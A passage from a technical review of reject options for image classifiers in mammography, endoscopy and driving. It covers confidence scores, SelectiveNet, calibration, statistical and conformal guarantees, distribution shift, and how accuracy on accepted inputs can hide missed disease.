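where a_t is 1 if checkpoint t disagrees with the final answer and 0 otherwise. The exponent k gives late disagreements more weight, and values from 1 to 3 worked best. With ten checkpoints and k = 2, disagreement at checkpoints 1 and 2 gives 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while disagreement at 8 and 9 gives 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. The reasoning is that a network settles early on easy images and keeps changing its answer on hard ones.

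The method needs no additional training. Rabanser found ten checkpoints enough when the system rejects at most 30% to 50% of its inputs, though this still requires ten passes per image. The signal weakens when training converges to almost identical networks, which he says can happen with very large networks or aggressive learning-rate schedules. Because the checkpoints all come from one training run, the method may also miss disagreement that would appear between networks with different starting points.

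### Distance from the training data

The scores so far all depend on the network's answers. An alternative is to measure how far an input lies from anything in the training set. Pixel distances are of little use, since shifting a photograph slightly changes almost every pixel, so engineers usually compare the numbers in one of the network's last layers. If h is that list of numbers for a new image, μ_c the average list for training images of class c, and Σ a matrix describing how the lists vary around their class averages, one common score is

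distance = the smallest value, over all classes c, of √((h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)).

This takes one pass and a little arithmetic. Another version looks up the nearest individual training images, which requires more memory and a search.

Distance is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs and is poor at detecting ambiguous ones. A whitish patch in dense breast tissue may lie very close to thousands of training images, about a third of which show cancer. Distance can also miss unfamiliar inputs. A network trained to separate pedestrians from posts may discard information that doesn't help with that task, so it may represent an overturned truck with almost the same numbers as an ordinary post.

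### Training the selector together with the classifier

All these scores are designed for a network trained to answer every input. Geifman and El-Yaniv argue that a network allowed to skip some inputs should concentrate on the rest during training, just as a student who may choose five of ten exam questions can study only the five easiest topics. Their network, SelectiveNet, has shared layers that feed two main outputs, the prediction f(x) and a selection value g(x) between 0 and 1. In use, the system answers when g(x) is at least 0.5.

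The user chooses a target coverage c before training. Let ℓ_i be the ordinary classification loss on training image i. The selective part of the loss is then

(sum of g(x_i) × ℓ_i) / (sum of g(x_i)) + λ × max(0, c − average of g)².

The first term is the average loss on the images the network accepts. The second is a penalty for accepting too few, with λ set to 32 in the experiments. Suppose four images have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, and the coverage target is 75%. Accepting all four gives an average loss of 0.65. Rejecting the last one lowers the average to 0.2 and adds no penalty, because coverage still meets the target. Accepting only the first gives a loss of 0.1 plus a penalty of 32 × 0.5² = 8. Training therefore pushes the network towards rejecting the hardest quarter and no more.

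SelectiveNet also has an auxiliary output, used only during training, which learns to classify every image. Its loss makes up half of the total. According to Geifman and El-Yaniv, without this output the network focuses on part of the training set before it has learned basic visual features, and tends to overfit to the wrong part.

The error rates on accepted CIFAR-10 images in 2019 were as follows:

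| Coverage | Highest softmax probability | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% |
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% |

At 80% coverage, the network classified 8,000 of the 10,000 test images and made about 69 errors instead of 84. The advantage was larger on a set of cat and dog photographs, where the error rate was 0.35% instead of 0.68% at the same coverage. On photographs of house numbers, there was no advantage at 95% coverage.

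Geifman and El-Yaniv also moved each trained network's selection threshold to test it at other coverages. The network trained for 90% coverage had an error rate of 0.79% when restricted to 80%, slightly lower than the 0.86% of the network trained for 80%. At 70%, though, its error rate was 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for the network trained for 70% and 0.42% for the plain softmax score. The 0.51% has a wide margin of error, but an operator who expects to move the threshold far can't count on keeping SelectiveNet's advantage.

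The experiments also show why engineers should not choose a threshold on the training images. A softmax threshold that accepted 70% of the training images accepted only 60% of the test images, presumably because a network is more confident about images it has learned from. SelectiveNet instead accepted too many test images, at 77%. Setting the threshold on a separate set of images largely corrects this, and those images need no labels if the only goal is to reach a target coverage.

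Deep Gamblers, which Liu and colleagues published in 2019, adds an "abstain" class to the ordinary ones. Training treats the probabilities as bets. The network divides one unit of money among the classes, the correct class pays o times the stake, and the money on "abstain" comes back unchanged. The loss is

−ln(o × p_correct + p_abstain).

Suppose the most likely class has a true probability q. A small bet on it returns o × q times the stake on average, while the same money left on "abstain" returns just the stake. The best strategy is therefore to keep everything on "abstain" unless q > 1/o. With o = 4/3, q must exceed 0.75, which is Chow's threshold for a rejection cost of 0.25.

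Once the probability q of the likelier class passes the limit, the ideal network gradually moves money from "abstain" to that class. With two classes and o = 4/3, the ideal share for "abstain" is 4 × (1 − q), which falls from 1 at q = 0.75 to 0.4 at q = 0.9. In this case the share is only a rescaled version of the highest class probability, so it ranks inputs in the same order. If the extra class produces a better ranking, the reason must be its effect on what the network learns.

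Later comparisons fit that explanation. Rabanser left SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and Monte Carlo dropout out of his tests because studies from 2020 and 2023 had found that a newer method, self-adaptive training, outperformed all three. Self-adaptive training also has an abstain class, and it gives that class more weight for training images on which the network's predictions remain uncertain. Following the 2023 study, Rabanser ignored the abstain output when deciding what to reject and applied a threshold to the highest ordinary class probability, so he was using the simple score again, but with a network trained differently.

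### Why the order matters more than calibration

Any adjustment that keeps the inputs in the same order, such as halving the scores of the ten mammograms, leaves the risk–coverage curve unchanged. A network can even be perfectly calibrated without ordering the inputs usefully. The network got seven of the ten mammograms right. If it gave all ten a confidence of 0.7, its confidence would match its accuracy, but the system would have no basis for choosing which to send to the radiologist.

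Some calibration methods make rejection worse. Histogram binning, for example, replaces every score in an interval with the accuracy measured in that interval. Four of the five mammograms with scores of 0.90 or more were classified correctly, so all five would get 0.80. The new scores are better calibrated, but they no longer rank the five mammograms, so a threshold can only accept all of them or none. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, advise against binning for this reason.

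Temperature scaling can change how images rank by confidence when there are three or more classes. For example, road images A and B have confidences of 0.67 and 0.64 at a temperature of 1, but 0.51 and 0.53 at a temperature of 2, so B now has the higher confidence. This cannot happen with two classes, because the confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits. A network that sorts mammograms into "healthy" and "cancer" therefore rejects the same images at a given coverage before and after temperature scaling.

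Rabanser and Papernot give a similar three-class example and argue that such swaps are rare, since two images have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This doesn't quite show that swaps are rare, because a crossing anywhere between 1 and the temperature an engineer ends up using is enough to swap a pair. Their experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, temperature scaling improved calibration across three network designs but barely changed how good the order of acceptance was. Other researchers they cite found small improvements in that order.

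### How far real scores fall short of the ideal

Rabanser and Papernot compare each system with an ideal one that accepts all its correct answers before any wrong one. If the network's accuracy without rejection is a, the ideal accuracy at coverage c is

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

They call the difference between this and the real accuracy the selective classification gap. For the ten mammograms, a is 0.7. At 70% coverage, the ideal system makes no errors and the real one has an error rate of 14%, so the gap is 14 percentage points. At 90% coverage, even the ideal system has to accept two of the three wrong answers, as the real one does, so the gap is zero.

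The results in Rabanser's thesis can be used to calculate the gap for several scores on CIFAR-100. All the methods compared have a 24.9% error rate at full coverage, so the differences come from the order in which they accept images. The figures are error rates on accepted images.

| Coverage | Ideal order | Highest softmax probability | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble of ten | Training instability | Ensemble and instability |
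|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% | 19.8% | 19.6% | 18.9% |
| 80% | 6.1% | 17.9% | 17.1% | 15.3% | 15.4% | 15.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 13.6% | 12.8% | 11.4% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| 50% | 0% | 7.1% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 5.4% | 5.1% |

At 80% coverage, the gap is 11.8 points for the softmax score. The most computationally demanding combination, which uses ten training runs and the checkpoints of all ten networks, reduces it by about a quarter, to 8.9. The instability score needs only one training run and does almost as well as the ensemble, although these results come from the person who developed it.

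Much of the remaining gap may be impossible to close, because the ideal order requires knowing which answers turned out to be right. Suppose a network has a 95% chance of being right on each of 800 images and a 50% chance on each of another 200. It gets about 860 right, so the ideal system would make no errors at 80% coverage. The best real score would accept the 800 easier images and reach 95% accuracy, leaving a gap of 5 points that no reordering can remove. A worse score that accepts 700 of the easier images and 100 of the harder ones would reach 89%, and only this additional loss of about 6 points is due to poor ranking.

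Rabanser and Papernot divide the causes further, into five:

- noise that makes the correct label unpredictable from the image
- a classifier too limited to find the best answer
- a wrong order of acceptance
- chance variation in a finite test set, which halves when the set is four times as large
- other practical faults, mainly incomplete training and distribution shift

Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is at most the sum of these five terms, but the printed formula for the second term does not match its description. The formula averages the difference between the probability that the network's answer is right and the probability of one fixed class, such as "cancer". If a mammogram has a 1% chance of showing cancer and the network labels it "healthy", the formula gives 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, although no classifier could do better. To match the description, the formula would have to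 use the network's error beyond that of the best possible classifier. Rabanser and Papernot also acknowledge that the causes interact, since a larger network often improves both the answers and their order. The five terms are more useful as a list of things to check than as amounts to add up.

Their experiments vary the causes of the gap from the ideal curve one at a time. On artificial data, two crescent-shaped groups of points, the gap grew when they added noise and shrank when they replaced a straight-line classifier with a small neural network. Larger networks also came closer to the ideal curve on CIFAR-100 and the car photographs. To study noise in real images, they took CIFAR images labelled by several people and tested the ones those people disagreed about most. The accuracy–coverage curve was lower for these images, as expected for ambiguous inputs. Of the scoring methods they compared,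 an ensemble of five networks reduced the gap most, and self-adaptive training reduced it slightly.

In two tests, distribution shift also moved the curve further below the ideal. The first added 15 types of corruption to CIFAR-10 images, including fog, snow, frost and motion blur, at five levels of severity. The second used Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system than its training images. The ideal curve already allows for the lower accuracy, so the wider gap means that the order of rejection had become less useful as well. A car in fog or a clinic with a new supplier of scans would need to reject more inputs but be less able to pick the right ones.

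Rabanser and Papernot also describe a test that a hospital or carmaker could run on its own labelled images. Engineers train a small second network to predict whether the first network's answer will be wrong, using the first network's internal numbers. If the second network predicts the errors better than the first one's confidence score does, that score doesn't capture everything those numbers show about the errors. On CIFAR-10, the second network gained almost nothing. On CIFAR-100, it gained a good deal over the softmax score, with or without temperature scaling. On the car photographs, it gained little over the ensemble but more over the other scores. A score that ranks inputs well can still fail this test if it is badly calibrated, because the test compares the sizes of the predictions as well as their order.

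The analysis counts every error equally, which Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge as a limitation. In screening, a score could have a small gap and still rank a missed cancer among the safest answers.

### Objects a detector never proposed

So far each image has had one answer and one score. A car's detector instead has to find an unknown number of objects in each frame. It typically scores many candidate boxes, drops those below a fixed score, merges boxes that overlap, and outputs a short list. A reject option that works on this list can flag a doubtful box, but it can't flag an object that has no box on the list.

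Suppose a frame contains four people and the detector outputs three boxes, all correct, with confidences of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.88. With a threshold of 0.75, the system accepts all three boxes. Its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is zero, even though it missed one of the four people. The undetected truck at Williston may have been such a case.

A test can reveal missed objects if it counts errors over all the labelled objects in the scene, not only the boxes the detector reports. A car on the road has no labels to check against, but one option is to keep weaker candidates. The system could report boxes that score above 0.5, treat those between 0.1 and 0.5 as possible objects that need another look, and drop the rest. This keeps a pedestrian who scores 0.3 but misses one who scores 0.02, and it also keeps many shadows and reflections.

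A network can also estimate whether each patch of road ahead is free to drive on, instead of looking for objects. Every patch then has a score that the system can compare with a threshold, even if the patch contains something the detector has no class for. The network can still be confidently wrong about a patch. Video offers a further check, because a person who appears in five frames but not the sixth is probably still there.

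### Pixels, tumours and whole scans

Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, which avoids the problem of missing scores, but someone then has to turn hundreds of thousands of scores into a decision about a patient. In a scan slice of 512 by 512 pixels, a round tumour 20 pixels across covers about 314 of the 262,144 pixels. A network that misses the tumour entirely but makes no other errors has a pixel error rate of 0.12%.

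Averaging the confidence over the slice hides the problem. Suppose that clear-cut pixels get 0.999 and doubtful ones 0.5, and compare three slices:

| Slice | Doubtful pixels | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small tumour, network undecided about all of it | 314 | 0.9984 |
| Large tumour, 100 pixels across, found correctly but with a blurred edge one pixel wide | 314 | 0.9984 |
| Small tumour, missed with high confidence | 0 | 0.9990 |

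The average cannot distinguish the slice that most needs a radiologist's attention from one where the network is unsure only about the outline. It ranks the missed tumour as the safest of the three. Using the least confident pixel is no better, because the network is unsure about the edge of nearly every tumour it finds, as it is with the objects in Kendall and Gal's street scenes.

A score for each suspected tumour is more useful. If three of five networks outline a region and two leave it blank, the disagreement is about whether there is a tumour at all, and a radiologist can look at that region. If all five outline it but their outlines differ by a pixel or two, the disagreement may matter for planning radiotherapy but hardly for deciding whether to call the patient back. A tumour that all five networks miss gets no score, just like an object that a detector draws no box around.

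Rabanser notes that rejecting a whole segmented image may be too coarse, but rejecting parts of it makes both the system and its training more complicated. He suggests that his instability score could extend to detection and segmentation, though his experiments cover only classification, regression and forecasting.

The unit also determines how often the fallback has to act. If rejections are independent, a system that rejects 1% of objects will reject at least one in about 18% of street scenes with 20 objects, and a system that rejects 1% of slices will reject at least one in about 63% of scans with 100 slices. The real figures would usually be lower, because neighbouring slices, or objects in the same fog, tend to be hard together. Even so, a threshold that rejects few slices can send a large share of patients to the radiologist. It makes sense to choose the unit according to what the fallback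 can do. A radiologist can examine one marked region, and a car can slow down for one doubtful patch of road, but a safe stop halts the whole car even if only a small part of the frame triggered it.

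## What can be guaranteed about the inputs a system accepts?

A confidence score ranks inputs but doesn't give the error rate to expect above a given threshold. If a system accepts 1,000 labelled images and gets five wrong, its observed selective risk is 0.5%, but that figure may partly reflect chance. Statistical methods can use such counts to bound the true rate, provided that future inputs resemble the labelled ones.

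### A search for a threshold that meets a target

In their 2017 paper, Geifman and El-Yaniv start with a trained network and m labelled images that played no part in its training. The user chooses a target error rate and a small number δ, the probability with which the guarantee may fail. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Sort the images by confidence score and place the threshold in the middle, so that the system accepts the more confident half.
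2. Count the n accepted images and the e errors among them, and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
3. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more images. Otherwise, raise it. Each move halves the range still to search.
4. Stop after log₂ m thresholds, rounded up.

The upper bound in step 2 is the value b that solves

sum over j from 0 to e of C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ′,

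where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing e errors or fewer if the true rate were b. For 1,000 accepted images, five errors and δ′ = 0.05, b is about 1.05%, twice the observed rate.

Trying many thresholds and keeping the best makes it more likely that the chosen one looks good only by chance. The algorithm therefore divides δ by the number of thresholds it tries. With 2,000 labelled images it tries 11, so δ′ is 0.05 / 11, and the bound for the same five errors rises to about 1.4%.

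This correction may be too small. The proof applies the binomial formula to each threshold as if it were chosen independently of the labels, but the search uses the labels to choose the next threshold. A safer design fixes every candidate threshold beforehand and divides δ by the number of candidates. The algorithm also returns the last threshold it tried, even if it narrowly missed the target, so an engineer should keep the last one that passed.

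### Two percent error on sixty percent of the images

The best-known result is for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 25,000 images to set the threshold and another 25,000 to test it. They report a guarantee, with 99.9% probability, that the top-5 error is at most 2%, at a coverage of 59%. A top-5 error occurs when the true class is not among the network's five most probable classes. On the accepted test images, the error rate was 1.89%.

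The published counts don't quite support the guarantee. The system accepted about 14,850 of the images used to set the threshold and got about 269 of them wrong. With the correction for 15 thresholds, the formula gives an error bound of about 2.3%. A bound of 2.0% would hold with a probability of only about 95%, even without the correction. Even so, the test error stayed below the stated bound in every experiment in the paper.

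Neither a car nor a clinic can use a list of five predictions that might include both "pedestrian" and "post". When Geifman and El-Yaniv required the network's top prediction to be correct, coverage at the same 2% error target was only 26%.

The guarantee doesn't cover the 40% of images that the system rejects. At a looser threshold, the same network accepted 95% of the test images with a top-5 error of 6.3%. This implies an error rate of about 14% on the images that only the looser threshold accepted, so a fallback needs a lower error rate on those images to reduce total errors. In a clinic, radiologists would still have to read 40% of scans, but that might be a worthwhile reduction in their work. A car that processes ten frames a second would reject an average of four each second, which is too many for it to make a safe stop every time. It would probably reject many frames in a row, because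 fog or low sun lasts for more than one frame.

### Conformal prediction and one-label answers

Conformal prediction gives each input a set of possible labels instead of a single answer. The method first computes a score for each labelled calibration case, such as one minus the probability that the network gave to the true label. For the ten mammograms above, the sorted scores are

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35, 0.55, 0.70, 0.94.

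Suppose the clinic wants the set to contain the true label at least 80% of the time. With n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of ε, the cutoff is the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. Here the position is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, so the cutoff is the ninth score, 0.70. The set for a new image includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. An image with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 gets one label, and an image with 0.60 and 0.40 gets both.

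If the new image comes from the same source as the other ten, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the combined order. It therefore has a 9/11, or 82%, chance of falling at or below the cutoff. This reasoning assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, but it assumes nothing about the network or the shape of the data's distribution.

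Papers on conformal prediction use "coverage" to mean the share of prediction sets that contain the true label. We can call this the capture rate to distinguish it from the share of inputs a system accepts.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues turn a two-class conformal predictor into a reject option by accepting an input only when its prediction set contains exactly one label. In the mammogram example, this means accepting images with a confidence above 0.70, so the method is another way to choose the threshold. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret an empty set, which occurs when no label passes the cutoff, as a sign of an unfamiliar input, and a two-label set as a sign of an ambiguous one. That interpretation depends on the score. With the softmax score used here, a cutoff of 0.35 would give an empty set to an image with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.50, even though that image is ambiguous.

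A 95% capture rate does not mean a 5% error rate on accepted inputs. A two-label set is never wrong and an empty set always is, so the remaining misses all fall among the accepted inputs. The selective risk is

(ε − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets.

If ε is 5%, 60% of the sets have one label and 1% are empty, the selective risk is 0.04 / 0.60, or 6.7%. If only 20% have one label and none are empty, the risk is 25%. The formula gives the average error rate over all accepted inputs, cancers and healthy cases combined.

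The formula is exact only in a version of conformal prediction that learns the true label after every answer and adds the case to its comparison set. A clinic would normally calibrate once and then leave the cutoff alone. For that situation, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues replace ε by a stricter value when choosing the cutoff:

ε − √(ln(1/δ) / (2h)),

where h is the number of calibration cases. With h = 1,000, ε = 5% and δ = 5%, the clinic has to run the method at 1.1% to claim a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. The paper then puts the stricter value into the formula for selective risk as well, which appears to be a mistake. The derivation only limits total misses to 5%, so with 60% one-label sets and no empty ones, the bound should be 8.3% and not 1.9%.

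*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) makes the related objection that the capture rate promised by the basic guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, while a clinic has only one. With 100 calibration cases and a target of 90%, about one calibration set in twenty would give a true capture rate below 85%.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, argue that nobody should use one-label sets to select accurate answers. They point out that a 90% capture rate is compatible with 80% correct single labels, 10% wrong single labels and 10% two-label sets. It is also compatible with 90% two-label sets and 10% wrong single labels, in which case every accepted answer is wrong. The formula gives selective risks of 11% and 100% for these two cases. A clinic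 can use it to estimate the risk after counting the sets, but can't choose that risk by setting ε alone. To limit selective risk, it is simpler to bound it directly, as Geifman and El-Yaniv do.

### How many cases a guarantee takes

Even a system that makes no errors in testing needs many test cases to support a strong claim. With no errors in n accepted cases, the binomial formula shrinks to

(1 − b)^n = δ.

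For 95% confidence, b is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3.

| Upper bound on the error rate | Accepted cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| one in a million | about 3 million |

A single error raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the last row would then need 4.7 million cases. The cases also have to be independent. A camera recording ten frames a second collects 3 million frames in 83 hours, but neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so they amount to far fewer than 3 million independent cases.

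To show with 95% confidence that a screening system clears at most 0.1% of the cancers it accepts, a clinic needs 3,000 accepted cancers without a miss. Assuming 6 cancers per 1,000 women, the clinic must screen at least 500,000 women, or a million if the system refers half of the cancers to a radiologist. Researchers can avoid processing all the healthy scans by collecting cancers from the archives of many hospitals, but the older images may come from scanners no longer in use.

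*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) shows that testing many thresholds increases the number of calibration images needed to guarantee a low error rate. The experiment compared five confidence scores on CIFAR-10, with 21 candidate thresholds for each score and three calibration set sizes. These 315 combinations were fixed before the calibration labels were used, and δ was set to 0.05 / 315 for each. At that δ, a 5% error bound requires at least 171 accepted calibration images with no errors, compared with 59 for a single threshold. With 250 calibration images, a score based on distance from the training data could not meet the 5% target at any threshold, and neither could a combination of distance, entropy and softmax probability. With 1,000 calibration images, entropy alone accepted 85% of the test images, with an observed error rate of 2.05%. Because this error rate was below the 5% bound, a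 larger calibration set might have let the system accept more images.

### A guarantee about the average case

All these bounds describe a rate over many inputs. A selective risk below 1% does not give the chance of error on a particular scan, and the error rate can be much higher in a particular group. When Mehrtens and colleagues tested photographs of seven skin conditions, the overall capture rate met its target, but the rate was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for melanoma, the class doctors most want to catch.

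Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, give a formula for how little an overall guarantee protects a rare class. If a share π of patients has the disease and the overall miss rate is at most ε, the capture rate among the sick is at least

1 − ε/π, or zero if that is negative.

With 6 cancers per 1,000 women, an overall capture rate of 99% does not guarantee that any cancers are captured. Guaranteeing a 90% capture rate among cancers using the overall rate alone would require an overall rate of 99.94%.

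Li and colleagues studied the problem in 123 lung-cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years. The system decided which patients to release as low-risk without human review. Its model came from another group with a higher death rate, so the researchers adjusted the risk scores to match the new group and calibrated one cutoff on all patients together. For a model based on clinical data, the adjustment reduced the share of patients sent for review from 100% to 42.5%, while the capture rate barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.910. But of the patients who died, the system released 39% without review.

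Calibrating a separate cutoff for each outcome reduced that figure to 1.7%, but the system then sent 95.6% of all patients to review because the calibration sets were too small. To guarantee a 90% capture rate within a class, the method needs at least nine calibration cases from that class, and these sets averaged about seven deaths. With fewer than nine, it has to include the class in every prediction set and can't release anyone. With calibration sets of 55 patients instead of 31, the system still sent 84.5% to review and released 6.7% of those who died. These percentages come from repeated splits of one small group of patients, so they illustrate the mechanism but are poor estimates for other hospitals.

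The same rule requires 999 cancers for a miss rate of 0.1%, and the cutoff is the score of the least suspicious-looking one. This is a third as many cancers as the earlier calculation required, because the guarantee is weaker. The 0.1% is an average over possible calibration sets, and for a single set of 999 cancers the 95% bound would be 0.3%.

### New scanners, new hospitals and fog

The guarantees also fail under distribution shift. Suppose a car has a selective risk of 1% on clear days and 10% in fog, and an engineer calibrates it only on clear days. If a tenth of the scenes it accepts in winter are foggy and the rest are clear, its selective risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, nearly double the certified rate, and testing on more clear-day images would not reveal the increase.

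Mehrtens and colleagues used the tumour dataset Camelyon17 to test the effect of changing hospitals. They trained networks on tissue images from three clinics and calibrated them on images from the same clinics. The capture rate met its target there but fell short at two other clinics. It also fell short when the researchers kept the original clinics and changed only the proportion of tumour images. The guarantee could therefore also fail at a hospital with the same scanner but sicker patients.

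*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes models that predict kidney disease from patient records. Their capture rate fell to between 0.22 and 0.25 on data from another source, against a target of 0.90. Two of the models still gave a single label to at least 99% of the patients, so they rejected almost none, even though about three quarters of those labels were wrong. The study used records rather than images, but nothing in the conformal method would prevent the same failure with scans.

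Fog has a similar effect on photographs. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), one method's capture rate on foggy images ranged from about 80% down to 41%, depending on the test condition, while another's stayed close to 90%. A method can protect its capture rate by adding more labels to each set, but a system that accepts only one-label sets would then reject more scenes. According to *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), the effect of fog, rain, snow and darkness on road-object detectors trained only on clear daytime scenes is still not understood well enough.

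Researchers generally acknowledge that their guarantees do not cover distribution shift. Gogulapati excludes it, and *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) claims no robustness to it.

### Repairing the guarantee

The most direct remedy is to recalibrate on labelled cases from the new setting. Mehrtens and colleagues did this with 1,000 images from the new clinics, and the capture rate met its target again. Recalibration works only if the new cases represent later ones, so a change of scanner or season may require repeating it. The hospital also needs enough cases of the rare class. A thousand consecutive mammograms would contain about six cancers, fewer than the nine needed to guarantee even a 90% capture rate among cancers. Mehrtens and colleagues add that, if enough labelled images are available, using them to improve the classifier might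 be better.

Weighting reuses the old calibration cases but counts each one according to how common such inputs are in the new setting compared with the old one. If 1% of the calibration scenes are foggy but 20% of winter scenes are, each foggy scene gets a weight of 20 and each clear one a weight of about 0.8. Engineers can estimate these weights without labels from the new setting. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) recommends weighting for brain scans from hospitals with different scanners. But among 1,000 calibration scenes, the ten foggy ones would carry a fifth of the total weight, so the result would depend heavily on a few images. Weighting cannot account for fog at all if the calibration set contains no foggy scenes.

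Weighting by input also assumes that the same image has the same probability of each label in both settings. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) expresses doubt that this holds for CT scans from different clinical settings. The assumption can fail even with identical scanners, because an ambiguous white patch is more likely to be a tumour in a population where tumours are more common.

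An alternative is to weight the calibration set by label, so that it has the same proportion of cancers as the new population. This assumes that cancers look the same in both populations, and that healthy cases do too. Li and colleagues tested a method of this kind on lung cancer. For a model based on scan features, it sent only 8% of patients to review but released 84.5% of those who died within two years. For the clinical model, it sent everyone to review.

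Engineers can also calibrate separately for each group, such as each scanner model or type of weather, so that good results on clear days can't compensate for bad ones in fog. The system has to identify the group before it accepts or rejects an input, which is easy for a scanner model and harder for patchy fog. Every group also needs its own calibration cases. Showing a miss rate of at most 0.1% for each of five scanner models would take 15,000 accepted cancers, which would mean screening at least 2.5 million women. A sixth model would have no guarantee until the clinic had collected cases for it.

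Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues also note that selective risk is harder to estimate when the groups are the labels themselves. A clinic can count how many women over 60 get a one-label set, but not how many women with undetected cancer do. It can therefore estimate the selective risk for an age group but only bound it for cancers. Calibrating on cancers alone still limits the share of all cancers that the system clears, which may be more useful for screening.

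Monitoring can show that a guarantee has failed, but it can't restore it. The kidney-disease paper recommends treating a fall in the capture rate as an alarm. A fall from 0.97 to 0.22 would be obvious within a few dozen patients if their true diagnoses arrived promptly. In screening, diagnoses often arrive late, because a missed cancer may appear only as an interval cancer months or years later. Misses are also rare. If the miss rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, the clinic would still see on average only one miss per 100 accepted cancers, or one for at least 16,700 women screened. Some methods adjust the cutoff automatically after each error, but they also depend on prompt labels, and they control the long-run average error rate, not the rate during a particular week of fog.

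## What does high accuracy on accepted inputs hide?

Accuracy on accepted inputs combines a rate for people with the disease and a rate for people without it:

accuracy = share with the disease × sensitivity + share without it × specificity,

where every term refers to accepted inputs only. A system can therefore raise its accuracy by clearing healthy people more reliably, or by accepting fewer sick ones, and still miss many of the tumours it accepts. When the disease is rare, even a valid bound on selective risk does not rule this out.

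### Endoscopy images of unfamiliar sizes

In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on images from inside the digestive tract. They trained five networks to separate normal images from abnormal ones, which showed polyps (growths that can become cancerous), inflammation of the gullet or bowel, or one of a few rarer findings. When they randomly split 6,746 public images into training and test sets, the averaged networks had 96.6% accuracy and a sensitivity of 0.945.

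The researchers then split the same collection by image size, as a stand-in for a change of equipment. They used the 837 images that measured 1349 by 1071 pixels for training and validation, and tested on the 5,909 images of other sizes. Accuracy fell to 68.3%, with a sensitivity of 0.461 and a specificity of 0.845. (The paper also gives 0.417 and 0.874 for the same test, which makes little difference here.)

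Rejecting the images with the highest entropy raised accuracy to 72.7% at 75% coverage, 77.5% at 50% and 85.2% at 25%. At 25% coverage, specificity was 0.985 but sensitivity was only 0.611, so the system raised almost no false alarms but missed about 39% of the positive cases among the images it accepted.

The formula above gives approximate counts from these rates. An accuracy of 0.852 implies that about 36% of the 1,477 accepted images are abnormal.

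| | Abnormal | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| All test images | about 2,470 | about 3,440 |
| Accepted, classified correctly | 321 | 938 |
| Accepted, misclassified | 204 | 14 |
| Rejected | about 1,950 | about 2,490 |

Of the 218 errors on accepted images, 204 are missed abnormalities. Rejection removed about 97% of the false alarms but only 85% of the misses. Rejecting three quarters of the images at random would have removed 75% of both. The system confidently called 1,142 images normal, and 18% of those were abnormal, although Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues conclude that abstention reliably picks out confidently normal cases.

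The rise in sensitivity from 0.461 to 0.611 also overstates the improvement, because the calculation excludes the rejected abnormal images. The share of all abnormal images that the system found by itself fell from 46% to 13%.

The published counts suggest two reasons why the networks missed so much. The full collection and the test set both contain 1,028 polyps, so the networks apparently never saw a polyp in training. Only about 170 of the 837 training and validation images were abnormal, and most of those showed an inflamed gullet. Training on so few abnormal images probably also biased the networks towards classifying images as normal.

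Entropy did not reveal this. It averaged 0.319 for polyps, compared with 0.504 for mild ulcerative colitis, a bowel inflammation. The networks found at most about 1,140 abnormal images in total, so they must have missed at least a quarter of the 1,548 images of polyps and inflamed gullets. The low entropy partly reflects confident mistakes, although Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues take it as a sign that the networks detect polyps reliably.

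The researchers acknowledge that the small training set contributed to the performance drop, and that image size may correlate with anatomy or type of disease. The experiment is therefore a severe stress test, not an estimate of how a new endoscope would affect performance. They also say that most of the remaining detection work lies in the rejected images, which must go to an expert, but no expert read them for the study. The networks were wrong on about 37% of those images, so an endoscopist would need a lower error rate to reduce total errors. That is probably achievable for polyps, but less certain for the mildest colitis, on which the researchers note that experts often disagree.

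In a second experiment on 73 patients with lesions of the larynx, the most confident quarter of the answers were all correct. That quarter covers only 18 patients, and 18 correct answers are compatible with a true error rate of up to 15%.

### Large gains on skin lesions and pancreatic cysts

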